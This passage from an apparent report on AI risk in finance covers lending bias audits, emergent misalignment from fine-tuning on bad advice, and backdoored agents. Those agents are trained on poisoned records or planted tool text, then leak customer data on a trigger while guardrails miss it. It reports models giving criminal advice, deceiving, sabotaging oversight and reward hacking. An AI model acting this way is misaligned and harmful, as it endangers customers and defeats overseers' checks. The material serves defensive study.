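Lee and colleagues found significant differences by sector and size in the first four models but not in GPT-4.1 or Mistral. They describe the size result as a preference for large companies. But the scores in the table show only how consistently each model chose. They ignore the sign of the difference, so a model that always sold large companies would score as highly as one that always bought them. Chance also raises the scores, since a model that flipped a coin each time would average about 0.25.

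The test of investment style paired an argument that a share's recent trend would continue with a contrarian argument that it would reverse. All six models sided more often with the contrarian argument, and the difference was significant in four. For GPT-4.1, the gap was 40 percentage points.

The researchers then tested whether the models kept their views when given contrary evidence. When the prompt contained only contrary evidence, the models almost always changed their decision. They changed it much less often when the prompt also contained supporting evidence, even though the contrary reasons outnumbered the supporting ones, for example by three to two. In the test of investment style, the researchers kept the number of reasons equal but made the contrary ones stronger. Even when the supporting reasons predicted a 5% move and the contrary ones a 15% move in the opposite direction, most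 models switched less than 60% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the weakest preference between the two styles, switched most readily.

Lee and colleagues note that a reasoning model could compare the percentages, so their test may be a poor measure of bias in such models. Their invented evidence is also much simpler than a real company report. *The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026) used real reports. It had DeepSeek-V3.1 score 3,575 company filings while playing different kinds of investor. The model scored energy companies lowest in almost every role and real estate companies highest overall. Its average score was +0.327 for real estate when it played an investor who only buys shares, and −0.270 for energy when it played one who bets on prices falling. Part of that difference comes from the role, which a firm can change in the prompt. The difference between sectors may also be partly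 correct, since energy companies may have had worse news to report.

Other studies reviewed in *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) found that models favoured particular financial products and that the order of two options affected which one a model chose. A firm can correct for order by asking the model twice with the options swapped, but there is no equally simple way to correct for a preference for a type of company.

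It is less clear whether models favour companies from their developer's country. The following studies are about politics and culture, and none asked a model to choose between American and Chinese shares. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) analysed 19,712 answers about tensions between the US and China. The developer's country accounted for about 12% of the variation in average answers, roughly as much as the language of the question. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025), 6.83% of DeepSeek-R1's answers in simplified Chinese contained Chinese propaganda, compared with 4.83% for an OpenAI model. The difference disappeared in English. Economics and finance were among the worst-affected topics. But *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found that DeepSeek's models, like OpenAI's, were closer to American than to Chinese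 cultural values.

### How many decisions it takes to see a gap

Suppose a guardrail checks a loan agent's decision to refuse an applicant with a credit score of 640 and heavy debts. Many lenders would refuse that application too, so the guardrail lets the decision through. The agent might have approved the same application from a white borrower, but the guardrail has no such application to compare.

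Bias is also hard to detect from a single trade, because an agent can give good reasons for buying shares in a large technology company or for passing over a small manufacturer. A limit on how much of a fund goes into one sector applies to many trades together, so it would catch an extreme tilt towards that sector. But a fund could stay within every sector limit and still lean heavily towards large companies.

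Finding a modest bias takes a lot of decisions. Suppose the agent approves 92% of applicants from one group and 88% from another, and that the groups are equally creditworthy. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real (80% power), and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is not. The number of applications needed from each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

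*p₁* and *p₂* are the approval rates, 1.96 sets the false alarm rate and 0.84 sets the power. With rates of 0.92 and 0.88, the result is 7.84 × 0.1792 / 0.0016, or about 880 applications per group. With only 100 per group, the auditor would miss the gap about 85% of the time. Because the gap is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of applications needed. Bowen and colleagues did a similar calculation to plan their experiment and found they needed 962 applications per group to detect a difference of 3.7 points.

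If the agent handles 200 applications a day and one in ten comes from the disadvantaged group, the bank would need about four weeks of decisions to detect a gap in approval rates. By then the agent would have wrongly refused about 22 people from that group. Even then, the bank could draw the wrong conclusion, because real groups often differ in income, debt and credit history. A gap may reflect those differences rather than bias, and equal approval rates may hide a bias against a group whose applications are stronger.

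### Matched pairs and proxies

Matched pairs avoid the problem of unequal groups. The auditor gives the agent two applications that are identical except for one attribute, such as the applicant's race, and compares the decisions. A bank can run this test on old applications before launch, without waiting for the agent to refuse customers loans.

Pairs also reduce the number of applications needed. Each applicant serves as their own comparison, so differences in income or debt between applicants cancel out. Only pairs with different decisions provide evidence of bias, and the number of pairs needed is roughly

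pairs = 7.84 × (share of pairs with different decisions) / (gap in approval rates)²

Suppose an auditor submits pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's race. If changing the race turns an approval into a refusal in 4% of pairs and never does the opposite, the auditor needs about 200 pairs to detect the four-point gap, compared with 1,760 separate applications. If 6% of pairs differ in one direction and 2% in the other, the gap is the same, but the auditor needs about 390 pairs.

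In Tripathy and Buckmann's test, only 22 of the 1,500 pairs received different decisions, 12 in one direction and 10 in the other. By the formula above, a test of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.9 percentage points, so their finding of no gap is quite strong evidence about how that model responds to names in that prompt.

The auditor should show the model the two copies of an application separately. When Vohra and Ravikiran put identical applications side by side under different names, the models ranked them equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models usually answered that it was a test of fairness or bias. But they also ranked applications equally when the only difference was a hobby, so the ties are not evidence of how the models treat race. When the applications differed in quality, the first one listed gained 0.11 positions,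 which was comparable to or larger than any difference between demographic groups.

Matched pairs can miss a bias that works through a proxy, an attribute that stands in for another. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose system learns that people from a certain postcode often fail to repay. If most people there belong to one ethnic group, the system disadvantages that group without receiving data on ethnicity.

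Suppose an auditor tests this system by changing only the applicant's name. Both versions of the application have the same postcode, so they receive the same decision. The audit therefore finds no bias, even if the two groups' overall approval rates are 92% and 88%. Comparing real decisions would reveal the gap, so a bank needs both tests.

The auditor could change the postcode as well, but then the two applications may differ in ways that matter to a lender, such as local house prices. Removing postcodes can make the predictions less accurate, and other inputs may still reveal the same information. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) proposes identifying inputs that are strongly related to demographic groups and adjusting them to weaken that relationship, instead of deleting them.

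Comparing real lending decisions across groups requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. US law bars lenders from collecting this information for most loans other than mortgages. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company's conventional credit model, therefore estimated borrowers' race and gender, which may have made gaps between groups look smaller than they were. Although the credit model used neither attribute, Black borrowers received lower interest rates, and women higher ones, than other borrowers with the same actual risk. A model that took race and gender into account could have reduced these gaps, but the law also prohibits this.

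Applicants could supply some of the missing evidence. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes collecting complaints and testing whether any group reports harm unusually often. The researchers tested this on 2019 mortgage data, looking for groups with high refusal rates among applicants whose debts were modest for their income. Hundreds of complaints could reveal a pattern that a single one would not, even without access to the bank's records. However, the method depends on people suspecting that something went wrong, which is hard when they usually see only their own refusal letter.

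### Whether training data is the cause

In the loan experiments, some models changed their recommendations when researchers changed an applicant's stated race or name. The experiments do not show where this tendency came from, because the researchers did not vary the training data. Cook and Kazinnik suggest that a model could learn it from text that expresses prejudice, or from statistics in the text that link race with loan outcomes, which the model then uses as a rough measure of risk. They see signs of prejudice but say they cannot cleanly separate the two explanations.

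The reversals between model generations suggest that pretraining text is only part of the explanation. The web's old prejudices did not disappear between 2023 and 2026, yet the bias in OpenAI's models changed direction and then faded in Gao and colleagues' hiring test. Developers may have filtered their text differently, but they also train models to avoid discrimination, which could overcorrect. The prompt may also contribute, since an application form that lists race next to income and debt could lead the model to treat race as relevant to the decision.

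For investments, Lee and colleagues suggest that models have stronger views about large companies because the training text contains more about them. This explanation is plausible but untested. A researcher could check whether the scores rise with the number of documents about each company, or train small models on different amounts of text about the same company. Graf and colleagues' experiments with planted comparisons, such as Boeing and Airbus, show that text can create a preference between companies, but they don't show that ordinary financial news created the preferences in these six models.

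A bank can act without knowing what causes the bias. For example, it can keep an instruction in the prompt that removes the gap, as long as the instruction still works in later tests. But if the bias is in the model's weights, it could return the next time the prompt changes.

### Comparison with loan officers and existing credit models

A biased model could still be an improvement if the people or software it replaces are more biased. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) analyzes confidential data on US mortgage applications. Lenders refused minority applicants more often, but differences in credit scores, debts and other visible risks explained most of the gap. A gap of one to two percentage points remained, at least partly because of risks the researchers could not observe.

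The 8.5-point gap in the 2024 experiment is much larger than the gap in real lending, but it appeared only when the prompt stated the applicant's race. The 1.3-point gap with names is a fairer comparison and is similar to the gap in real lending. These two gaps still measure different things, because the names changed the model's recommendation on otherwise identical applications, while some of the gap in real lending may reflect real differences in risk.

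Bowen and colleagues also compared GPT-4 Turbo with real lenders on 1,000 approved mortgages. After they adjusted for credit scores, debts and loan size relative to property value, real lenders charged Black borrowers about 3 basis points more than white borrowers, and the model recommended about 6 more when it did not know their race. Both gaps could be due to chance. When told the borrower's race, the model recommended 43 basis points more. Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates, which suggests the extra interest was unjustified, but the sample is too small to rule out a difference of several percentage points.

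Language models can also be compared with existing underwriting software. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found that minority borrowers had less access to loans than otherwise identical white borrowers, even with the same loan officer. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost. Those systems are conventional programs built to assess credit, so the result is weak evidence about language models. For now, a bank also has little reason to replace them with a language model. In Bowen and colleagues' test, GPT-4 Turbo's suggested interest rate predicted missed payments better than the lenders' own pricing did, but it added no significant predictive power beyond the credit score.

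A model is easier to test for bias than a loan officer, because a bank can run it on thousands of matched pairs and check the results. But a biased model can affect every applicant at every bank that uses it, whereas a biased loan officer affects only the people they deal with.

Lenders are more likely to use language models for tasks that support a credit decision than for the decision itself. DAPLab's *MortarBench* (2026), a test for mortgage agents, includes tasks such as matching wages to an employer's records and flagging large deposits for closer checks. If an agent flagged deposits more often for applicants with foreign names, their loans would take longer and some applicants might give up, but the bank's approval rates could still show no gap between groups.

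## Fine-tuning on bad financial advice

A bank can also introduce bias itself by fine-tuning a model on its own records. If some of those records contain bad advice, the model may learn to give similar advice, and it can also start behaving badly on subjects well outside finance. In a 2025 study, published in *Nature* in 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

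Training on secure code did not have this effect. In the original tests, training on the same insecure code did not have it either when the user had requested the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The harm therefore seemed to depend on what the code implied about its writer.

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with wrong advice in eight subjects, including personal finance. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to get money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. This may be partly because the scoring excluded absurd answers, which were more common after training on obviously wrong advice. The result is still worrying for a bank,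 because a reviewer is more likely to overlook subtle errors.

### The risky financial advice dataset

Several later studies use a dataset that Edward Turner and colleagues published in 2025. It contains about 6,000 financial questions with reckless answers written by a language model, such as advice to put emergency savings into volatile investments. Turner and colleagues also made datasets of bad medical advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a newer dataset that has both a good and a bad answer to each question, so researchers can compare models whose training differed only in the quality of the advice.

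To measure emergent misalignment, researchers ask the fine-tuned model questions outside its training subject, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, which roughly means how harmless and well-intentioned the answer is. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and high enough for coherence to rule out gibberish.

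In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, each on a different one of Turner and colleagues' financial, medical and sports advice datasets. They asked each copy 168 questions, eight times each, and had a DeepSeek model judge the answers. The copy trained on financial advice gave misaligned answers 34.5% of the time, compared with 26.8% for medical and 27.3% for sports. On a different set of nine questions, the rates were 50.7%, 38.9% and 41.7%, so they depend heavily on the questions.

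*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured misalignment rate can change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The order of the three subjects is therefore more informative than the exact percentages, though it comes from only one small model.

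The effect also occurs in larger models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 40.7%, and its average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. Its honesty score on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

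A standard safety test may not detect any of this. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 14B on the financial dataset. They tested the model with eight harmless questions, and it gave harmful answers. But its responses to harmful requests stayed largely the same, so they saw no strong sign of the effect on StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model complies with such requests.

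### Mixing bad advice with ordinary data

All the training examples in the experiments above were bad. A bank's records would be mostly sound, so it matters what happens when only some of the examples are bad.

For *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B separately on the financial, medical and sports datasets, producing six models. Each training mixture was equal parts bad advice and ordinary chat. Only the Qwen model trained on bad financial advice showed substantial emergent misalignment, in 18% (±8 percentage points) of its answers to ten questions. The rates for the other five were negligible.

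Other studies found less protection. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also added chat data to the three kinds of bad advice, and found that this reduced misalignment slightly at best. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. A bank can't treat any of these figures as a safe limit for bad data in its own records.

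A low rate can also be misleading. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026, *Conditional misalignment*) trained models on a mix of insecure code and helpful conversations. They asked the models ordinary questions, then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with the formatting instruction |
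|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The ordinary data hid the misalignment but did not remove it. The models still gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the bad part of their training data, even when that part was only 5% of the total.

A second experiment is closer to a bank's situation because the good and bad examples looked alike. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that used fish also contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question included "in the maritime industry". When a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, the rate was 8.7%. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard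 test of truthfulness.

Suppose a bank fine-tunes an agent on 20,000 old letters to customers, and 1,000 of them come from a branch that pushed risky bonds on pensioners. The bank tests the agent with general questions and finds nothing wrong. The agent might still behave badly when a customer mentions those bonds or when a request is laid out like that branch's letters. Nobody has shown this with a bank's records, but the risk is serious because an agent's daily work resembles its training data much more closely than a general safety test does.

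Adding more good letters to the training data may not help. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studied a Qwen model trained on medical data in which triggers accompanied the bad advice. With no harmless data, the model gave misaligned answers 22.8% of the time when the trigger was present and never when it was absent. With 50% harmless data, the figures were 19.2% and 0.5%. A bank would do better to write test questions that match the subjects and layout of its own records, especially those from unusual branches or periods.

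### Why the damage spreads

One explanation is that the model learns what kind of speaker would give the bad answers. If pretraining teaches a model to play many characters, as Marks and colleagues propose, some of them will be reckless or malicious. Strengthening one of those characters makes the bad advice in the fine-tuning data more likely, which lowers the training loss. It also strengthens the character's other habits, so the model behaves badly on other subjects too.

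Wang and colleagues found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many features, to look for features that became more active after training on wrong advice. The one that affected misalignment most also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing this feature's activity made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and reducing it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. Several other important features were linked to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

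The researchers also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding wrong answers instead of giving it examples to copy. It became misaligned too, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. A reward carries far less information than a written example, so the broad misalignment probably drew on something the model already had.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises work by researchers who found that models trained on different bad datasets develop a similar internal direction for general misalignment. The researchers argue that training settles on this direction because it is more stable and gives a lower penalty than learning to behave badly on only one subject. For example, a model could learn separate rules for savings, pensions and loans, or it could make a single shift towards reckless answers in general.

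Haseeb and Tahir estimated the direction in each of their three models from 50 questions, each with a misaligned and an aligned answer:

*v* = (1/50) Σ (*mᵢ* − *aᵢ*)

Here *mᵢ* is the model's average internal activity over the misaligned answer to question *i*, and *aᵢ* is the average over the aligned answer. They then measured how strongly each of 368 attention heads (the parts of a model that carry information between words) pushed the activity in this direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three models, which would be very unlikely by chance.

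To check that these heads affected behaviour, they replaced the outputs of each model's top five with those from the original Qwen model. The finance model's rate of misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5%, but averaged 55.3% when they replaced randomly chosen heads instead. The medical model's rate fell only from 38.9% to 22.9%, so other parts of the model must also contribute. All three models started from the same original, and the answers used to find the direction came from the medical model. Both facts may have made the models' mechanisms look more alike.

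The two explanations are compatible, because a model could represent a kind of speaker as a direction in its activity. But some of the internal change may be unrelated to bad advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared training on four kinds of bad data with training on four kinds of harmless data. On one measure, the harmless mixture produced about 90% as much change as the bad one. Without such a control, researchers could mistake an effect of training on varied data for a sign of misalignment.

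*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) investigates another possible cause, training a model to give answers that contradict its own beliefs. If this is a major cause, a bank's honest mistakes might do less harm when the model does not know they are wrong. Researchers have not settled which explanation is best.

### Attempts to repair the model

The simplest remedy is more training on good examples. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their insecure-code GPT-4o model on 120 examples of secure code, which removed almost all of the misalignment. Fine-tuning on good health advice worked nearly as well, leaving a misalignment rate of 0.5%.

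Rao and colleagues at first saw even faster recovery with the financial dataset, after only 40 good examples. They then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared when they made the lengths similar. They conclude that the evidence for both emergent misalignment and its repair is weaker than earlier studies claimed.

A repaired model may also keep some misalignment that ordinary questions do not reveal. Dubiński and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 10,000 helpful conversations. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but with the formatting instruction, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned. At that rate, a test of 100 answers has only about a one in three chance of including a misaligned one, even if the tester uses the right instruction. A 95%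 chance would require about 730 answers.

Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent the problem during training. Developers add an instruction that accounts for the bad examples, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leave it out when they use the model. The model should then link the bad behaviour with the instruction instead of learning it as its normal conduct. This worked on ordinary questions, but GPT-4.1 models trained this way still gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, including one that described the model as a direct, honest assistant. Training models on their own outputs or on examples with written reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

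A bank could also try to remove the bad records, but it would have to choose carefully which ones. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing 20% of the bad examples lowered the misalignment rate by five percentage points or raised it by ten, depending on which ones the researchers removed. The paper also cites tests of several changes to the training method, such as penalising the model for moving too far from its original outputs. None kept the narrow behaviour while completely preventing the broad one.

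Instead of training the model further, Herbster and colleagues found a direction for honesty in the original Llama model and steered the finance-trained version towards it. The two methods they used reduced its misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2% and 20.8%, and raised its MASK honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%. Both honesty scores were higher than before the financial training, so a model can become more honest and still give many misaligned answers.

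Steering can also damage useful abilities. The first method lowered the original Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 82.2% to 65.8%, while the second lowered it only to 78.9%. Both methods need access to the model's internal activity, which a bank usually lacks if it rents the model.

Consistency training rewards a model for giving similar answers when the wording or the method of producing the answer changes. For example, a developer might train a model to give the same advice about an emergency fund whether or not the customer says they are willing to take big risks. The method needs few human labels, but it could strengthen a fault that the model shows consistently.

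Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven consistency training methods on 108 models with implanted faults. Emergent misalignment usually decreased, despite the paper's title. It fell in 72% of the 160 runs in which a model produced its own new training answers. The other two methods reduced it in 95% of runs, by about 17 percentage points on average. Training models on their own answers without checking for consistency also reduced it in 80% of runs, but by less than one point on average, so many of the reductions may be too small to matter.

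Consistency training did entrench one fault, sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Sycophancy decreased in only 25% of runs. The test used arithmetic, but an AI financial adviser with the same fault might approve whatever plan a customer proposed. Sycophancy increased greatly in a Llama model without assistant training but hardly at all in the assistant version, the kind a bank would normally use. Consistency training also made models somewhat more likely to comply with harmful requests in 489 of 494 runs, so a developer should repeat the safety tests afterwards.

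### How closely the experiments match a bank's records

Real archives of financial advice contain the work of many people over many years. Most of that advice was probably reasonable, and some of it turned out badly only because markets fell. By contrast, a language model wrote the answers in these datasets to be bad, often in a similar style, which may make it easier for a model to learn a single reckless character from them.

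Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on human-written text. They found broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. This result is reassuring for a bank with ordinary records, but the researchers call this part of their work preliminary, and they did not test an archive with a concentrated set of bad advice.

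Some evidence comes from more realistic training. Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks. It became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which cheating during reinforcement learning led to wider misalignment. Some of that misalignment remained after later training on people's preferences, but only in certain contexts.

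All the finance results above come from written answers to questions, so they do not show how often an agent with the same training would make a harmful payment or approve a bad loan. The experiments also used older commercial models and open ones, not the strongest models of 2026. The large difference between Qwen and Gemma on the same mixture of financial advice and chat suggests that a result for one model may not hold for another.

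For a bank, bad financial advice may matter more than bad behaviour on other subjects, because slightly too risky advice is harder to notice than a suggestion to commit robbery. Mixing ordinary chat into the training data can stop the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects, but it does not correct the financial advice. It could even make the fault harder to find by removing the strange answers that would have alerted the bank. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which their tests showed no misaligned answers, so tools that read a model's internal activity might give an earlier warning.

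## Agents trained on tampered records, and the guardrails that missed it

Developers teach an agent its job largely by fine-tuning it on records of completed tasks. Each record shows what the agent received at every step, such as a web page, a customer's message or a tool's output, and what it did next. Training on these records makes the agent more likely to take similar actions in similar situations.

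Paying people to produce thousands of training records is expensive, so developers often record a strong teacher model doing tasks on websites or with tools, then fine-tune a smaller, cheaper student model on those records. In some projects, other models filter the records for quality, so a tampered record can reach the student without anyone reading it.

Souly and colleagues left open whether training an agent to take a harmful action requires more poisoned data than training a chatbot to produce gibberish. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Malice in Agentland*, using agents they trained. They work mainly at ServiceNow, a business software company, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

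### Three points of attack

The researchers studied three parts of the supply chain that an outsider could reach:

- **The records.** An attacker provides a dataset in which some of the records contain a trigger followed by a harmful action.
- **The base model.** An attacker publishes a model that already has a backdoor, and a developer downloads it and fine-tunes it on clean records.
- **The websites and tools.** An attacker controls a page or tool that the teacher uses while collecting records, and plants text there that makes the teacher misbehave. The misbehaviour enters the training data although the attacker never had access to it.

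Boisvert and colleagues use the term "environment poisoning" for the attack that comes through websites and tools. It begins as a prompt injection, where an agent is misled by text it reads during one task. Fine-tuning then makes the student more likely to do the same thing whenever it reads similar text.

The researchers used two standard tests of agents. In τ-Bench, an agent looks up and changes orders or bookings for customers of a simulated shop or airline. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on simulated websites. When the trigger appeared, the poisoned agent leaked the customer's personal details or the user's request to an outside server and usually carried on with its task. The tests involved no live systems or real customer data.

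### How many records it took

The shop agent learned from 4,000 clean records plus the tampered ones. Forty tampered records had no effect, 80 caused a leak in about 1% of triggered tasks, and 100 caused one in 97%. On the websites, the clean data consisted of 45,000 single steps. There, 225 tampered steps were the fewest that had any effect, and 454 caused a leak in 99% of tasks. These numbers are close to the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed. But neither experiment varied the amount of clean data, so the results do not show whether the number of tampered records matters more than their share of the data.

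When 5% of its training records were tampered with, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights leaked data in 47% of triggered tasks. Versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights all leaked in more than 99%, so a larger model gave no protection. The backdoor also carried over to other work. The 7-billion-weight shop agent still leaked data in 82% of triggered tasks when it handled airline bookings.

A developer who checked only how well the agent did its job would probably have been pleased, because training on the tampered records still made it much better. The 7-billion-weight model completed 23% of the shop tasks before fine-tuning, 42% after training on clean records and 35% after training on records of which 5% had been tampered with. The gap between 42% and 35% is small enough to be due to chance, and a developer who had bought the tampered dataset would have no clean version for comparison.

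Environment poisoning worked about as well. The shop agent leaked in all triggered tasks and the web agent in 92%. Before fine-tuning, the planted text already made them leak 17% and 41% of the time, respectively, so the poisoned records made an existing vulnerability much worse.

The attack is harder to hide when the harmful action interferes with the task. In another experiment, the trigger made the web agent go to an attacker's website in 69% of tasks, but the agent completed only 5% of its assigned tasks, which a developer would notice.

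### Clean training did not remove the backdoor

To test the danger from a poisoned base model, Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples. The leak rate stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena. Tampered data had made up half of the original shop dataset and a quarter of the original web dataset, so a weaker backdoor might fade sooner.

Reinforcement learning did not stop the leaks either. The researchers rewarded a poisoned shop agent for completing clean tasks. Its success rate rose from 35% to 45%, but its leak rate only fell from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in this training, and even if it had, the reward would not have penalised the leak, because the agent could leak the data and still finish the task.

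A newer method, described in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), has done better. The defender plants a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger, hoping to displace the unknown one, and then trains the model to forget the harmless one. Across 115 experiments, planting the harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and the forgetting step removed almost all of the rest. A bank could try this without knowing what an attacker had planted, but without the original trigger it couldn't directly check whether the method had worked.

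### What the guardrails detected

Boisvert and colleagues ran four openly available guardrail models on the training data before fine-tuning. The first number in each table cell is the detection rate, the percentage of tampered examples the guardrail flagged. The second is the false-alarm rate, the percentage of clean examples it flagged.

| Guardrail | Web data, tampered with directly | Shop data, tampered with directly | Web data from poisoned pages | Shop data from a poisoned tool |
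|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11 / 0.06 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| AprielGuard | 3.19 / 0.62 | 4.3 / 6.3 | 69.3 / 0.0 | 9.7 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99 / 0.80 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46 / 9.32 | 7.8 / 51.8 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 20.8 / 50.3 |

A useful detector needs a detection rate well above its false-alarm rate. In most of these pairs the two rates are nearly equal, so an alarm is almost no evidence of tampering. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged about half of the clean shop records because they contained addresses and card details, which are normal in such records. In the test with the poisoned tool, it often flagged a customer's message but missed the planted text, and the researchers did not count those flags as detections.

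AprielGuard did much better on web data from poisoned pages, flagging 69% of the tampered examples and none of the clean ones. Removing the flagged examples would still leave more than 370 of the original 1,242 tampered ones. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this is enough for a backdoor, since 225 had some effect in their earlier experiment. But they did not train an agent on the filtered data, and 370 is between the 225 that barely worked and the 454 that almost always worked. AprielGuard might therefore have weakened this attack considerably.

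The researchers also ran two guardrails, Granite Guardian and LlamaFirewall, alongside the finished agents and set each to stop the task if it flagged anything. The environment-poisoned shop agent still leaked data in every triggered task with either guardrail. LlamaFirewall lowered the web agent's leak rate from 92% to 85%, and Granite Guardian made no clear difference.

One further defence, Watch the Weights, compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning:

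*ΔW* = *W* (fine-tuned) − *W* (base)

It extracts the main directions of this change and measures how strongly the model's internal activity follows them during ordinary tasks, which sets a normal range. It then flags any task outside that range. The method caught every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks in τ-Bench and all of those in WebArena. If one task in 1,000 contained the trigger, the shop's staff would have to find it among about 970 alarms. The false alarms were partly due to the data used to set the normal range. Most of the τ-Bench sample came from a general collection of tool-use examples, so legitimate airline tasks looked abnormal. A better sample might lower the false-alarm rate, but a developer would have to collect one for each new use of the agent. Other methods search a model for the trigger itself.

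### One payment, checked at every step

The guardrails mostly classify text or actions as harmful or harmless, and in these attacks each one looked harmless on its own. In a hypothetical case, a firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and tampered training records have given the agent a backdoor. When an invoice contains a certain ordinary-looking phrase, the agent pays the right amount to the wrong account. A joinery company then sends an invoice for £4,800 that contains the phrase.

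| Step | Check | Information the check uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice arrives | Filter on inputs | The text of an ordinary invoice | Passes |
| The agent looks up the supplier | Filter on tool results | The company's name and its account, ending in 3301 | Passes |
| The agent requests a payment | Output guardrail | £4,800 to an account ending in 7745, with an invoice number | Passes |
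| The payment system receives the request | Limit of £10,000 per payment | The amount | Passes |
| The payment system looks up the payee | Match with the approved supplier list | The requested account and the one on the list | Blocked |
| The day ends | Log | Every step above | Staff can see which agent made the request and when |

The payment request looks normal on its own, because every firm sends money to accounts with numbers like that. The evidence is the difference between 3301 in the second step and 7745 in the third, and a guardrail that receives only the request cannot compare the two numbers. Making the guardrail stricter would not help, because it would block good payments as readily as bad ones.

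The supplier match works without any information about backdoors or triggers. It would also stop the payment if the agent had made a typing error.

Without the match, the money would go out, but the joinery company would eventually ask why it hadn't been paid. The leak in Boisvert and colleagues' study was harder to notice because the customer still got what they had asked for.

### Limiting the damage

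Controls such as the supplier match belong to a group that security specialists call containment. They restrict what an agent can do, so they can limit harm from a hidden fault that nobody has identified. The firm could apply several to its payment agent:

- **Permissions.** The agent can pay suppliers on the approved list but cannot edit the list. If it could, it might add the wrong account first, and the match would then succeed.
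- **Caps.** The payment system limits each payment and the total per day. With a daily cap of £50,000, a fault that stayed hidden for 20 working days could cost at most £1 million, and one found the next morning could cost £50,000.
- **Independent confirmation.** Before the first payment to a new account, an employee calls the supplier on a number that did not come from the agent or the invoice.
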